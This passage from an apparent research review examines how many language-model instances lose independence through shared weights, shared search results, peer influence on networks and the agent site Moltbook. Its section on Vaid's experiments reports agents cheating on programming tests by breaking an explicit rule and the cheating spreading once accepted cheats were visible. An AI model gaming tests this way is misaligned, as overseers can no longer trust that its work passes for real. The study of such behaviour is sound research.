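But Olmo also lost variety among its correct answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at those, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained on mathematics, 83% on a test of following format instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. Variety among attempts is valuable when someone can check the answers. On HumanEval, Instruct solved fewer problems than Think with a single attempt (81% against 88%) but more with 16 attempts (98% against 96%).

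Convergence also makes a widespread mistake harder to outvote. For every Olmo model tested on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, a vote of 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer. For questions with many valid answers, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often give only a few standard ones. Accuracy scores do not measure this loss of diversity, because each of those answers is correct.

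### One document read many times

Fine-tuning affects every instance of a model, but retrieved documents can differ between instances. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) tested what happens when many instances read the same document. A small model read memos about fictional companies and calculated each company's revenue from three figures. The figures deviated somewhat from the true revenue, so its report could be wrong because of the memo or because the model miscalculated.

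The error of a single report had a variance of 9,177. When 32 instances read the same memo, the error of their average still had a variance of 7,510, so they counted as only 1.2 independent reports. They would have counted as 2.8 if their calculation mistakes had been independent. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between mistakes made on the same memo. From Bara's figures, we calculate that shared mistakes in reading the memo caused about 59% of the error that extra readings could not remove, and the memo itself caused the other 41%.

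Using separate memos made a large difference, even though the same model read them all. Bara calculated 95% intervals for the true revenue, treating all reports as independent. The intervals contained the true value 93% of the time with 16 reports from 16 memos, but only 40% of the time with 16 reports from one memo.

Shared weights alone therefore did little harm in this experiment. But Bara invented the companies so that the model could not have learned about them in training. On real questions, instances share the same prior beliefs, so giving them different documents may help less.

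The wording of reports also doesn't reliably reveal that they share a source. Bara used a program that groups similar explanations to estimate how many sources four reports had. Changing the style of the explanations changed the estimate by 1.4, but increasing the number of source memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara imposed the styles artificially, so we don't know how often style would distort the estimate in practice.

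### How one search result misleads many instances

Bara gave the memos to the instances directly. If instances search for themselves, a wrong page can reach many of them as follows:

1. Instances with the same question write similar search queries, partly because they share weights and fine-tuning.
2. The search index ranks pages by how well they match the query. Similar queries to the same index tend to produce the same top results.
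3. Each instance decides what to open from very little information. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), for example, agents saw five results per search, each with a title and a 500-character preview.
4. The instances that open the wrong page all have the same claim in their contexts, and may misread the rest of the page in the same way.
5. If they publish what they conclude, the error appears on more pages, and later searches find what looks like independent confirmation.

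The last step matters because agents seem to favour repeated content. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) sorted retrieved passages into groups with similar content. All the research agents it tested tended to use larger groups and ignore smaller ones. The groups Gemini used averaged 4.0 passages, compared with 2.5 for those it ignored.

Suppose 1,000 instances search the same index, and on 5% of questions the top-ranked page gives a wrong answer. Each instance opens this page 90% of the time and then believes it 80% of the time, so 72% adopt the error. Apart from this, each instance is independently wrong 10% of the time. The 1,000 instances then count as only 5.7 independent ones, and their majority is wrong on 5% of questions, whereas without the bad pages it would almost never be wrong.

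If the instances are split evenly among ten indexes whose bad pages affect different questions at random, each instance makes as many errors as before. But the 1,000 instances now count as 55 independent ones, and their majority is wrong on fewer than one question in a million. Real indexes would do worse because they cover many of the same websites.

Using different models would not solve the problem if they all search the same index. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different models can fail together through a corrupted index, shared monitoring data or a common tool.

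### Giving instances different documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, ran three agents with the same model and prompt on 250 prediction-market questions, with up to 20 documents per question. In one condition, every agent read all the documents. In the other, the agents shared half and divided the rest. After the agents exchanged views once, Li and colleagues averaged their forecasts. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) was 0.1815 with full sharing and 0.1647 with divided documents. Always forecasting the average rate of yes outcomes would have scored 0.1782.

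However, the agents with full sharing also saw one another's numerical forecasts, while those with divided documents saw only arguments and the documents they cited. When Li and colleagues hid the numbers in the full-sharing condition too, its score improved to 0.1649, almost the same as with divided documents, which leaves the benefit of different documents unproven on those questions. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents still helped after this correction, with a score of 0.2212 against 0.2426 for full sharing.

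Before the agents read one another's views, they disagreed about equally in both conditions. With divided documents, 72% of this disagreement remained at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, so most of it came from the documents the agents had read.

Li and colleagues also describe a simple model in which every document adds an independent error and each agent averages over the documents it reads. The correlation between two agents' errors is then the fraction of an agent's documents that both have read. If three agents share 10 of 20 documents and split the rest evenly, the correlation is 75% and they count as 1.2 agents. If all three read all 20, they count as one agent, but we calculate that the variance of their average error is 20% lower. Dividing documents can therefore raise the effective number of agents while making their average less accurate, because each agent reads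 fewer documents.

One example shows how a vivid document can mislead a whole group. Agents estimated the chance that the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during a television appearance. She did not, but the agents with full sharing settled on 68%, influenced by an interview in which she had used the word. When the documents were divided among the agents, two started at 68% and 72% and the third at 22%. After the exchange, all three were below 30%.

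Li and colleagues credit the division of documents, but the third agent can't have been missing the interview. The other two agents had both cited it before the exchange, and no two agents received the same private document, so it must have been among the shared documents. The third agent had it too but gave more weight to how rarely such specific predictions come true.

Direct evidence on shared retrieval is therefore limited. Both Bara and Li et al. chose the documents for their agents, so neither experiment shows how often instances that search for themselves retrieve the same page. Researchers seem to have tested shared memory even less.

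Retrieval can also make a model's answers more varied. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models into individual claims and measured how many different claims the models made about each of 155 topics. Models with access to search results made more varied claims than models that relied on their training alone, but all of them were less varied than a baseline of 40 web pages from an ordinary search. Claims also became more varied over three years in most model families.

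This result comes from a setup that favours variety, because Wright and colleagues matched different passages to different prompts and shuffled the order of the more relevant ones. Instances that all receive the same top passages might not benefit. The gain also differed between countries, and was larger for topics about the United States, where the search results themselves were more varied.

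## Experiments with language-model agents on networks

Models that don't interact can be alike only through common causes, so to study copying we need experiments in which agents read one another. Whether the voter model's result carries over to such agents depends on whether they copy their neighbours roughly as voters do, and whether a few well-connected agents, or hubs, change how the population behaves. There is a lot of evidence on copying, most of it against the voter model, but much less on hubs.

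### How an agent responds to its peers

A voter's chance of switching is proportional to the share of its neighbours that disagree with it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how Gemini 1.5 Flash's chance of switching depends on this share. They told the model that it had earlier answered yes or no to a question, for example about green energy, and that a certain share of its ten peers disagreed. They repeated each case 30 times.

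The graph was S-shaped. The model rarely changed its answer when few peers disagreed and nearly always did when almost everyone disagreed, with the shift happening over a fairly narrow range. On the green energy questions, the share of disagreeing peers at which it switched half the time was between 55% and 95%, depending on the wording and on whether its earlier answer was yes or no. For GPT-4o-mini, that share was around 40% to 50%.

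These thresholds affect whether a whole population reaches agreement. Suppose every agent reads all the others and switches only if at least 70% of them disagree. A 60–40 split then never changes, because even the minority sees only 60% disagreement. An 80–20 split soon becomes unanimous. Voters without noise would eventually agree in both cases. If the threshold is 45%, agents on both sides of an even split keep switching, and the split persists.

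In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied single exchanges between two agents. Eight open models, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each started from a stated probability that a claim was true, received one peer's probability, and gave a new one. The 73,080 measurements covered 45 claims, 49 pairs of starting positions, four wordings of the peer's message, and controls with no peer.

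A voter would either keep its own number or adopt the peer's, and an agent that averages would choose a number between them. The models' new numbers fell outside the range between the two numbers in 22% to 68% of exchanges. Much of this was drift that also occurred without a peer. If we count only moves against the drift, the figure falls to 4% to 13% for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest.

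When the two numbers were at least 30 points apart, the models moved away from the peer in 5% to 24% of exchanges, which a voter never does. This count doesn't subtract the drift, so it probably overstates how often a peer's opinion repels a model.

Much stronger models can respond to a single example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' work, including cheats that the system had accepted:

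| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example raised GPT-4.1's rate of copying by 77 percentage points, and the next two together raised it by only 8. If copying were proportional to the number of examples, three would have had about three times the effect of one. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, so it produced no cheating that could spread.

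No single rule fits these results. Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored a few dissenters on a matter of opinion, whereas several GPT models needed only one example of a cheat that worked. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models agents that shift part of the way towards each message they receive. Its model becomes the voter model on a complete network only if each message completely replaces the listener's view. None of the measured agents consistently behaved that way.

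### Separating conversation from drift

Agents can become more alike during a conversation for reasons unrelated to it. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated this convergence from the effect of the conversation with a *solo reference*. They also ran each group's agents for the same number of rounds without contact, so that each agent saw only its own earlier text.

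Each group had 25 agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. Every agent had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and a starting stance, from −1 to +1, on a contested political question. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. In each of ten rounds, each agent wrote two or three sentences, after reading its neighbours' latest texts from the second round on. A separate model scored the stance of each text.

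Fadel and colleagues combined three models, four topics and three random seeds to make 36 populations. They ran each population alone and on three networks: a complete network, a small-world network (a ring with a few shortcuts) and two loosely connected blocks. The variance of the stances started at an average of 0.573 in every condition.

| Condition | Neighbours per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss |
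|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world | 6.0 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two blocks | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Complete | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended less varied than their solo reference, a set of agents that talked to nobody, in 98 of 108 runs. Variety fell by 86% on the complete network, but conversation doesn't account for all of that loss, because about half of it also occurred among the solo agents. Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. The prompts may explain part of it, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance.

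The rest of the loss doesn't look like voter copying, in which each agent adopts the stance of one random peer per round. We calculate that nine such updates on the complete network would have removed about 31% of the variance. The actual groups ended with 77% less variance than even the solo agents.

They also ended in more extreme positions. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 agents held the same stance, always at one end of the scale. Only eight of the 25 agents had been assigned an extreme stance, so if agents had only copied each other, a unanimous stance would be extreme about a third of the time. The scoring model tends to overstate how extreme a text is, usually by one step, but this can't easily explain why stances became more extreme in groups and less extreme in solo runs.

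The effective number depends on how much the group's average varies between occasions, so the variance within a group does not measure it. If groups discussing one question end up in favour in some runs and against in others, 25 agents count as little more than one on that question. If the groups always end on the side the model is biased towards, their average hardly varies between runs, and the agents count as few only when we compare different questions.

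Fadel and colleagues could not show that the network mattered. The only clear difference was between the complete and small-world networks, and it was no longer significant when they used agents' self-declared stances. Agents in the complete network also had four times as many neighbours, which could explain the difference. The small-world groups kept somewhat more variety than the two-block groups, whose agents had a similar number of neighbours. Voter theory predicts this because opinions spread slowly around a ring, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

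None of the networks had hubs. We estimate that κ was at most about 0.1, so the effective size never fell below about 23 of the 25 agents. We can therefore learn a lot about conversation from the experiment, but almost nothing about the effect of uneven degrees.

Changing how agents read one another had a larger effect than the choice of network. In one of three strategies that Fadel and colleagues tested, an agent answered twice, with the opposing arguments in a different order each time, and changed its stance only if both answers moved the same way. The strategy also reminded agents of arguments that had nearly disappeared and sometimes confronted them with the opposite case. It cut the number of one-sided endings from 53 to 5, but the variance still fell by half in 91 of 108 runs, typically about one round later than without the strategy.

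### Do central agents decide the outcome?

In a classic model by Morris DeGroot, agents repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they can see. This model is closely related to the voter model, because the expected state of a voter that copies a random neighbour is the average of its neighbours' states.

DeGroot's agents end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting opinions, with more weight on central agents. If links run both ways and agents trust all their neighbours equally, the weights are proportional to degree, as in the voter model, and their squares add up to 1 / N_eff. If the starting opinions are also independent and equally variable, the group's conclusion varies as much as a plain average of N_eff of them. In a star, half of the conclusion comes from the hub's starting opinion. A hub has this extra influence only if starting opinions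 affect the group's conclusion.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested the speed and outcome of this process. They ran groups of 20 agents, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. They prompted each agent to give its own opinion a specified weight and to divide the remaining weight equally among its neighbours.

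The time it took for disagreement to halve closely followed the theoretical curve, which depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's table of weights. The closer this eigenvalue is to 1, the more slowly averaging removes differences.

However, the forecast that gives central agents the most weight predicted the final opinions poorly, with a root mean squared error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move in favour of it.

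This counts against the idea that hubs decide what a group of agents concludes, but it doesn't test hubs directly. Most of the networks were random, and we estimate that κ was only about 0.1 to 0.3, so a plain average of the starting opinions would have given a similar forecast and probably failed too. The forecast failed because the model's own leaning on each topic largely replaced the agents' starting opinions.

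All 20 agents share that leaning, and this common cause would make them behave like only a few agents across topics on any connected network. Hubs could still matter, because an agent's random changes of mind during the discussion also spread further if it has many readers. The noisy voter model is mainly about these changes, but comparing starting and final opinions does not measure them.

### What "network topology does not matter" means

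Dhayalkar simulated larger populations and reached a similar conclusion about outcomes. For each model, Dhayalkar turned the measured exchanges into a function that predicts an agent's new probability from its previous probability and a peer's. This function replaced the model in simulations of 10,000 agents, where each agent heard from one random neighbour in each of 30 rounds. Each model had 1,620 runs on 27 networks.

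The analysis uses two measures of each network, its *algebraic connectivity* and its mean degree. Algebraic connectivity is an eigenvalue that shows how quickly averaging would even out differences across the network, and it is zero if the network is in separate pieces. Together, the two measures explained essentially none of the variation in the population's final average.

Degree heterogeneity did vary in these simulations. One of the three network families grows by preferential attachment and has hubs, while the other two have fairly even degrees. But Dhayalkar did not use the variance of the degrees as a predictor, and algebraic connectivity is no substitute for it. We can see this in three of the networks on which Dhayalkar ran 12 real agents:

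| Network of 12 agents | Mean degree | κ | N_eff | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0.27 |
| Star | 1.83 | 2.27 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Complete | 11 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The ring and the complete network have the same effective size (N_eff), but the ring has the lowest algebraic connectivity and the complete network the highest. The star's algebraic connectivity is between theirs, but its N_eff is less than a third as large.

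A more basic problem is that N_eff predicts how widely the results of separate runs scatter around their average, not the average itself. If voters start with random states, the final share in state 1 averages 50% over many runs on both rings and stars. A regression on the final average would therefore find no effect of the network even if the voter model were exactly right.

These models' own tendencies affected the group's final beliefs far more than the network did. In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final probability assigned to false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the large simulations, for four of the eight models, the population usually came to believe common myths. The wording of messages also mattered. With everything else held fixed, the final results for the four wordings differed by an average of 0.12 to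 0.43, depending on the model.

Dhayalkar also made up to 10% of the agents zealots, whose confidence that the claim was true stayed at 95%. We calculate that if the other agents had each copied one random neighbour per round, as in the voter model, about 96% of them would have held the zealots' opinion after 30 rounds on a well-mixed network. The zealots actually moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15. Mostly they prevented consensus, which for one model fell from 91% of runs to 17%. The agents therefore behaved very differently from the voter model, at least when small models exchanged only percentages.

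### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether behaviour spreads through larger networks. The experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents running GPT-5.6-luna, and each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in each round and 64 that worked honestly, leaving 191 that could decide for themselves. No submission carried an "accepted" label.

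Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those with none cheated 2% of the time. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

Most of the early cheaters must have found the idea themselves rather than copied it. The planted cheater had six neighbours, so at most 3% of the 191 agents could have seen its cheat by the first round in which 11% cheated. The agents shared a model and a problem, and seeing honest teammates fail may also have pushed them towards cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

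No agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem, despite the planted cheater. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem and, judging by the numbers, different networks received the second one. So the cheating failed to spread in those networks, rather than agents picking it up and later dropping it.

Vaid tested that outside the networks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

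The gap between 44% and 2% therefore probably overstates the effect of exposure. If the comparison pools both problems, or networks with and without warnings, it partly reflects differences between those networks. The experiments in which Vaid chose what the record contained are better evidence that agents copied.

Every agent had six neighbours, so κ was zero and N_eff was 256 in all 12 networks. The experiment therefore tests contagion but not the effect of uneven degrees. Vaid compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, with randomly linked ones. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but there were too few networks to tell whether the difference was real.

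### Networks with hubs

At least three groups of researchers have placed language-model agents on networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents play a game in which they earned nothing unless they all chose the same colour, and each earned slightly more if it was the colour that agent preferred. Each game lasted up to 50 rounds, and there were 30 games in each condition.

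These are the numbers of games that reached agreement when agents could see their neighbours' colours but not send messages, with equal numbers preferring each colour:

| Network | Mean degree (our estimate) | ChatGPT 5.6-sol, of 30 games | Six open models, of 180 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 3.8 | 28 | 1 |
| Random | 7.0 | not tested | 19 |
| Small-world | not estimated | 23 | 1 |
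| Cliques of four, joined in a ring | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT agreed most often on the network with hubs, as voter theory predicts, but the difference from the small-world network could be due to chance. The open models did better on random networks than on networks with hubs. In a similar experiment that Jones and colleagues cite, people did better on networks with hubs, agreeing in 20 of 27 games, compared with 11 of 27 on random networks. The agents' random networks had nearly twice as many links per agent as their hub networks, so we can't tell whether the hubs or the number of links mattered.

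The failure on cliques is easier to explain. ChatGPT and Mistral Large, the most successful of the larger open models, tended to choose the colour most of their neighbours had chosen. In a clique of four that all show red, every agent has mostly red neighbours and so stays red, even if the next clique is blue. Voters would not get stuck like this, because a voter sometimes copies a lone neighbour who disagrees. When ChatGPT agents could send messages to their neighbours, they described what lay beyond their own clique, and they reached agreement in 18 of 30 games.

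In another condition, which tested hubs more directly, Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected agents a preference for red and the other 31 a preference for blue. The open models agreed in 26 of 180 games, always on blue.

If these agents were voters that started with their preferred colours, red's chance of winning would equal the red agents' share of all link ends. We estimate that share at about 30% in a typical network of this kind, which would make the chance of red winning none of 26 games about one in 10,000. But voters have no lasting preferences, while the 31 agents in this game always had a reason to return to blue. In the human experiments that Jones and colleagues cite, well-connected minorities often won.

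Hubs seem more powerful if the agents placed there never give way, unlike the five agents in the colour game, which could give up red. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, had agents play a naming game, in which pairs of neighbours try to settle on the same name. Hubs agreed with their partners slightly earlier than other agents, because they interacted more often. The most efficient way to sway the population was to place a few agents with fixed opinions at its hubs. This matches the voter model, where a node that never changes has more influence if more nodes copy it.

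In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) used networks of 100 agents that grew by preferential attachment. They varied *homophily*, the tendency of agents to link to others with the same opinion. Pairs of neighbours debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts are replaced. An agent that accepted its opponent's argument moved one step closer to the opponent's opinion on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one step away.

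Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted towards "yes" when the population started evenly split, while Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions. The Gemma agents began to change them once the prompt included their neighbours' opinions. As in the other experiments, the choice of model largely determined whether opinions changed.

Cau and colleagues designed one experiment to study homophily, but it also bears on hubs. With no homophily, every link joins agents from opposite camps, so a minority of ten agents holds half of all link ends and its members become hubs. In the voter model, this would raise the minority's chance of winning from about 10% to 50%. Llama populations did shift strongly towards the minority's opinion when there was no homophily, but stayed mostly on the majority's side when homophily was higher. Gemma showed the same pattern when it was given its neighbours' opinions.

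This is suggestive, but the minority always held the "yes" opinion, which Llama favoured anyway. When Llama agents knew their neighbours' opinions, the minority grew at every level of homophily short of complete separation, so it could win without relying on its hubs. Cau and colleagues also used only one network for each level of homophily, so they couldn't separate the effect of homophily from the peculiarities of each network.

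### Varying degrees alone

To isolate the effect of uneven degrees, researchers would have to change the variance of the degrees while keeping the mean fixed, and measure how much the population's average fluctuates. No published experiment with language-model agents appears to have done this. Passaro and colleagues come closest in design because they controlled the degree structure of their networks, but they studied how agreement forms and how a few fixed agents can sway it, which does not give an effective number of agents.

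Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead kept degrees equal and varied other features of the network. Eight of their ten networks had 100 agents with 19 neighbours each but differed in features such as clustering. The other two were a lattice and a complete network. They ran each network ten times, with 80% of agents starting at "yes" and 20% at "no".

Two of the eight networks never reached agreement, and another two reached it in only 40% and 50% of runs. The lattice always reached agreement, in about five rounds, while the complete network never did. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert swapped the two answers, so that 20% of agents started at "yes", all ten networks agreed on "no" within about five rounds.

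Gemini's switching thresholds can explain the result on the complete network. Each "no" agent there saw 81% of the others disagree, but on this kind of question Gemini needed at least 85% disagreement to switch from "no" to "yes" half the time. It needed at most 70% to switch from "yes" to "no", so a "yes" minority that saw 81% disagreement soon switched. By contrast, neither answer has an advantage in the voter model, where a 20% minority on a complete network wins one time in five.

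These results make it harder to design a test of how degrees affect the outcome. If agents respond to thresholds, clustering can determine whether they agree at all, so a fair comparison has to match clustering as well as mean degree. It also has to use a question on which the model has no bias toward either answer, because a bias will push every run toward the same answer and hide the fluctuations.

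Dhayalkar's experiments with groups of 12 real agents perhaps come closest to providing the needed data. The ring and the star have almost the same mean degree, but N_eff is 12 for the ring and 3.7 for the star. If agents averaged opinions as in DeGroot's model, the variance of the final opinion across random starts would be 3.3 times as large on the star as on the ring. About 25 runs on each network would usually be enough to detect that difference. Dhayalkar ran 160 groups on each, with five random starts for every combination of four claims and eight models, but reports how the network shifted the final average, not how much the runs varied around it.

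## What deployed agents and systems show

In the experiments above, researchers chose the network, the question and often the agents' starting opinions. Deployed agents find their own reading material, and outsiders can usually record only what the agents write. The largest public record comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topical communities, comment on posts and vote.

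### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, but most of them never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found 184,909 that had posted or commented by 6 October, or about 12%. The share is nearer 7% if we use the 2.6 million registrations given in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). In the first twelve days, 46% of active accounts posted or commented exactly once, according to *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026).

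It is unclear how many people were behind the agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106,916 accounts on the social network X were linked to agent profiles, and almost all of these accounts were each linked to only one agent. The two counts may cover different populations, because a script could register agents in bulk, while linking an X account required a person to verify the agent. One person can also hold many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had a default picture and no description.

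We also don't know how closely these people steered their agents, because none of these studies measured it directly. An owner installs the agent software, writes the agent's instructions and can tell it what to post, which is why Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, call the site a hybrid human–AI system. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have controlled individual posts. That is convincing for the busiest accounts, but many other accounts posted only once, and a person could easily have dictated that post.

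### A few very central agents

Attention on Moltbook was extremely uneven. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have equal amounts and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. The upvote figure may be unreliable, because the most upvoted post in their data had 886,840 upvotes, while no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger crawl of the same dates had more than 7,858.

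Comments are better evidence about who reads whom, since an agent that comments on a post has presumably read it. In a snapshot from 2 February, Hou and Ji found that a tenth of the 17,417 agents received nearly half of all incoming links. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) covers about 40,000 agents. The median agent had received comments from 6 others, the mean was 14.4, and the most popular agent had 1,031 commenters. The study also found a densely linked core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the total. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a few accounts, such as eudaemon_0, rank near the top on all three of the paper's centrality measures.

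To calculate the degree-based effective size, N_eff, we need the mean squared number of readers, which none of these papers reports. We can still put limits on it:

- In the network of Sodano and colleagues, no agent has more than 1,031 commenters, so the mean square is at most 1,031 times the mean. N_eff / N is therefore at least 14.4 / 1,031, or 0.014.
- In Hou and Ji's network, the top tenth of agents have nearly five times the mean number of incoming links. Their squares alone make the mean square more than twice the squared mean, and N_eff / N is at most about 0.4.

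That is a wide range, and the estimate would be very different if agents were influenced by the comments they see instead of the authors they comment on. The ten most active commenters up to 8 February, listed by Li and colleagues, wrote about 42% of the 1.84 million comments, and the busiest alone wrote 9%. If agents copied from randomly chosen comments, two agents would pick the same author at least 2.5% of the time. By our calculation, N_eff would then be between 28 and 40, although 18,285 accounts wrote comments.

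The agents could still have shown more than 40 independent behaviours, because the effective number, N_var, also depends on how often they copy. With an N_eff of 40, the strong-noise formula of Carro and colleagues gives an N_var of 119 for the 18,285 accounts if half of all updates were copies, 4,800 if a tenth were, and 17,700 if one in a hundred was. Much of the commenting was spam, which other agents may have ignored. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of the comments they had stored were on 0.8% of posts, which automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments.

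### Did the agents influence one another?

Li and colleagues tested whether agents on Moltbook copy each other, using 290,251 posts and the comments on them. They turned each post into a vector, as in the studies of diversity above, and checked whether an agent's writing changed after contact with others.

The study's most direct test was whether agents pick up ideas from posts they comment on. It measured how similar the agent's 20 posts before the comment and 20 posts after it were to the post it had commented on. If the agent had picked up ideas, the later posts should be more similar. Because a topic in the news could make everyone's posts more alike, the study repeated the calculation as a baseline, using random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change in similarity was about zero, and the results largely overlapped with the baseline. A comparison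 of word sequences gave the same result.

In a second test, Li and colleagues checked whether agents learned from votes. For each run of ten posts by an agent, they measured whether its next ten posts were more like the three with the highest scores or the three with the lowest. They then shuffled the scores at random and repeated the test. The agents moved no closer to their highest-scoring posts with the real scores than with the shuffled ones.

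They also split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into two halves. Agents changed little between the halves, and the most active changed least. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

These results make strong, lasting influence on what agents wrote about unlikely, but they leave room for weaker or briefer copying:

- An agent needs about 40 posts for a full comparison before and after a comment. In the sample of Price and colleagues, only 1.5% of posting accounts had written more than ten.
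- Averaging over 20 posts hides short-lived copying. If an agent repeated the other's post once and then returned to its usual topics, the average similarity would rise by only about 0.04.
- Agents probably comment on posts close to what they are already writing about. When they later move on, their similarity to those posts falls, which could cancel out a real influence. Random posts do not correct for this.
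- The baseline posts may have influenced the agent too, since it could have read them without commenting.
- The voting test had little to work with. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts had no upvotes, so many of an agent's "best" and "worst" posts must have had the same score.

Individual posts also remained varied. The average similarity between posts from different days stayed low, and each post's ten nearest neighbours from the same day stopped getting closer after the first three days. However, Li and colleagues had first removed every post that had more than 1,000 identical copies. That is reasonable for studying conversation, but it excludes the most uniform behaviour on the site.

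Their figures for the average post come closest to measuring N_var. Individual posts differed widely, but the average vector for one day was almost identical to that for the next, with a similarity close to 1. Suppose two posts have an average similarity of 0.1. If a day's posts were equivalent to 100 independent ones, we calculate that the averages of two days would have a similarity of about 0.92. The similarity would be 0.991 for 1,000 independent posts and 0.9991 for 10,000. So each day's posts were probably equivalent to well over 100 independent ones, but "close to 1" is too imprecise to distinguish 1,000 from 10,000. This comparison also can't detect a bias that all agents have every day.

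### Lasting hubs and passing ones

Li and colleagues also concluded that Moltbook had no lasting hubs, which seems to contradict the network studies. They built a separate network for each day and ranked agents by PageRank, a score that is high for agents who receive comments from other high-scoring agents. The top ten agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and which agents ranked highest changed from day to day.

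Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dominant. In Li and colleagues' data, the account that received the most comments, eudaemon_0, received 4,462, which is only 0.24% of all comments but 94 times the average for an author. The top ten agents' share almost has to fall when a network grows from 19 agents to more than 20,000 in a week, even if its degrees stay just as uneven. Li and colleagues also counted "supernodes", the agents above the largest gap in the ranking. They never found more than nine on one day, but the largest gap in a very uneven ranking is nearly always close to the top, so the count is a poor measure of how uneven the network is.

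The rest of the disagreement arises because Price and colleagues and Sodano and colleagues combined all the comments they had collected across days into a single network. In such a network, an agent that attracts ten new commenters a day has 120 after twelve days, while one that appears for an afternoon stays at ten. Accounts from the first days of Moltbook remained active for 85 hours on average and the latest arrivals for less than one hour, so the combined network shows large differences in degree that may not exist on any single day.

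Adding up links over time can also hide hubs. Suppose 1,000 agents each copy one post a day. Every day a different agent supplies half of what the others copy, and the rest is spread evenly. After 1,000 days each agent has been the hub once, and the accumulated network is perfectly even. But on any one day, two agents have a 25% chance of both copying the hub, which corresponds to an N_eff of about 4. A population can behave like a small one without any lasting leaders, as long as its members read the same thing at the same time. For copying, the relevant network is the one that exists while a typical opinion lasts, and nobody has measured how long opinions last on Moltbook.

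### One instruction file for everyone

Moltbook's agents also had an unusually visible common cause for their behaviour, a checklist published on the site. Once an owner installed the Moltbook add-on, the agent regularly downloaded the checklist and carried it out step by step. From 5 February it did so every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the checklist and two related files, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes.

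| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on posts and comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
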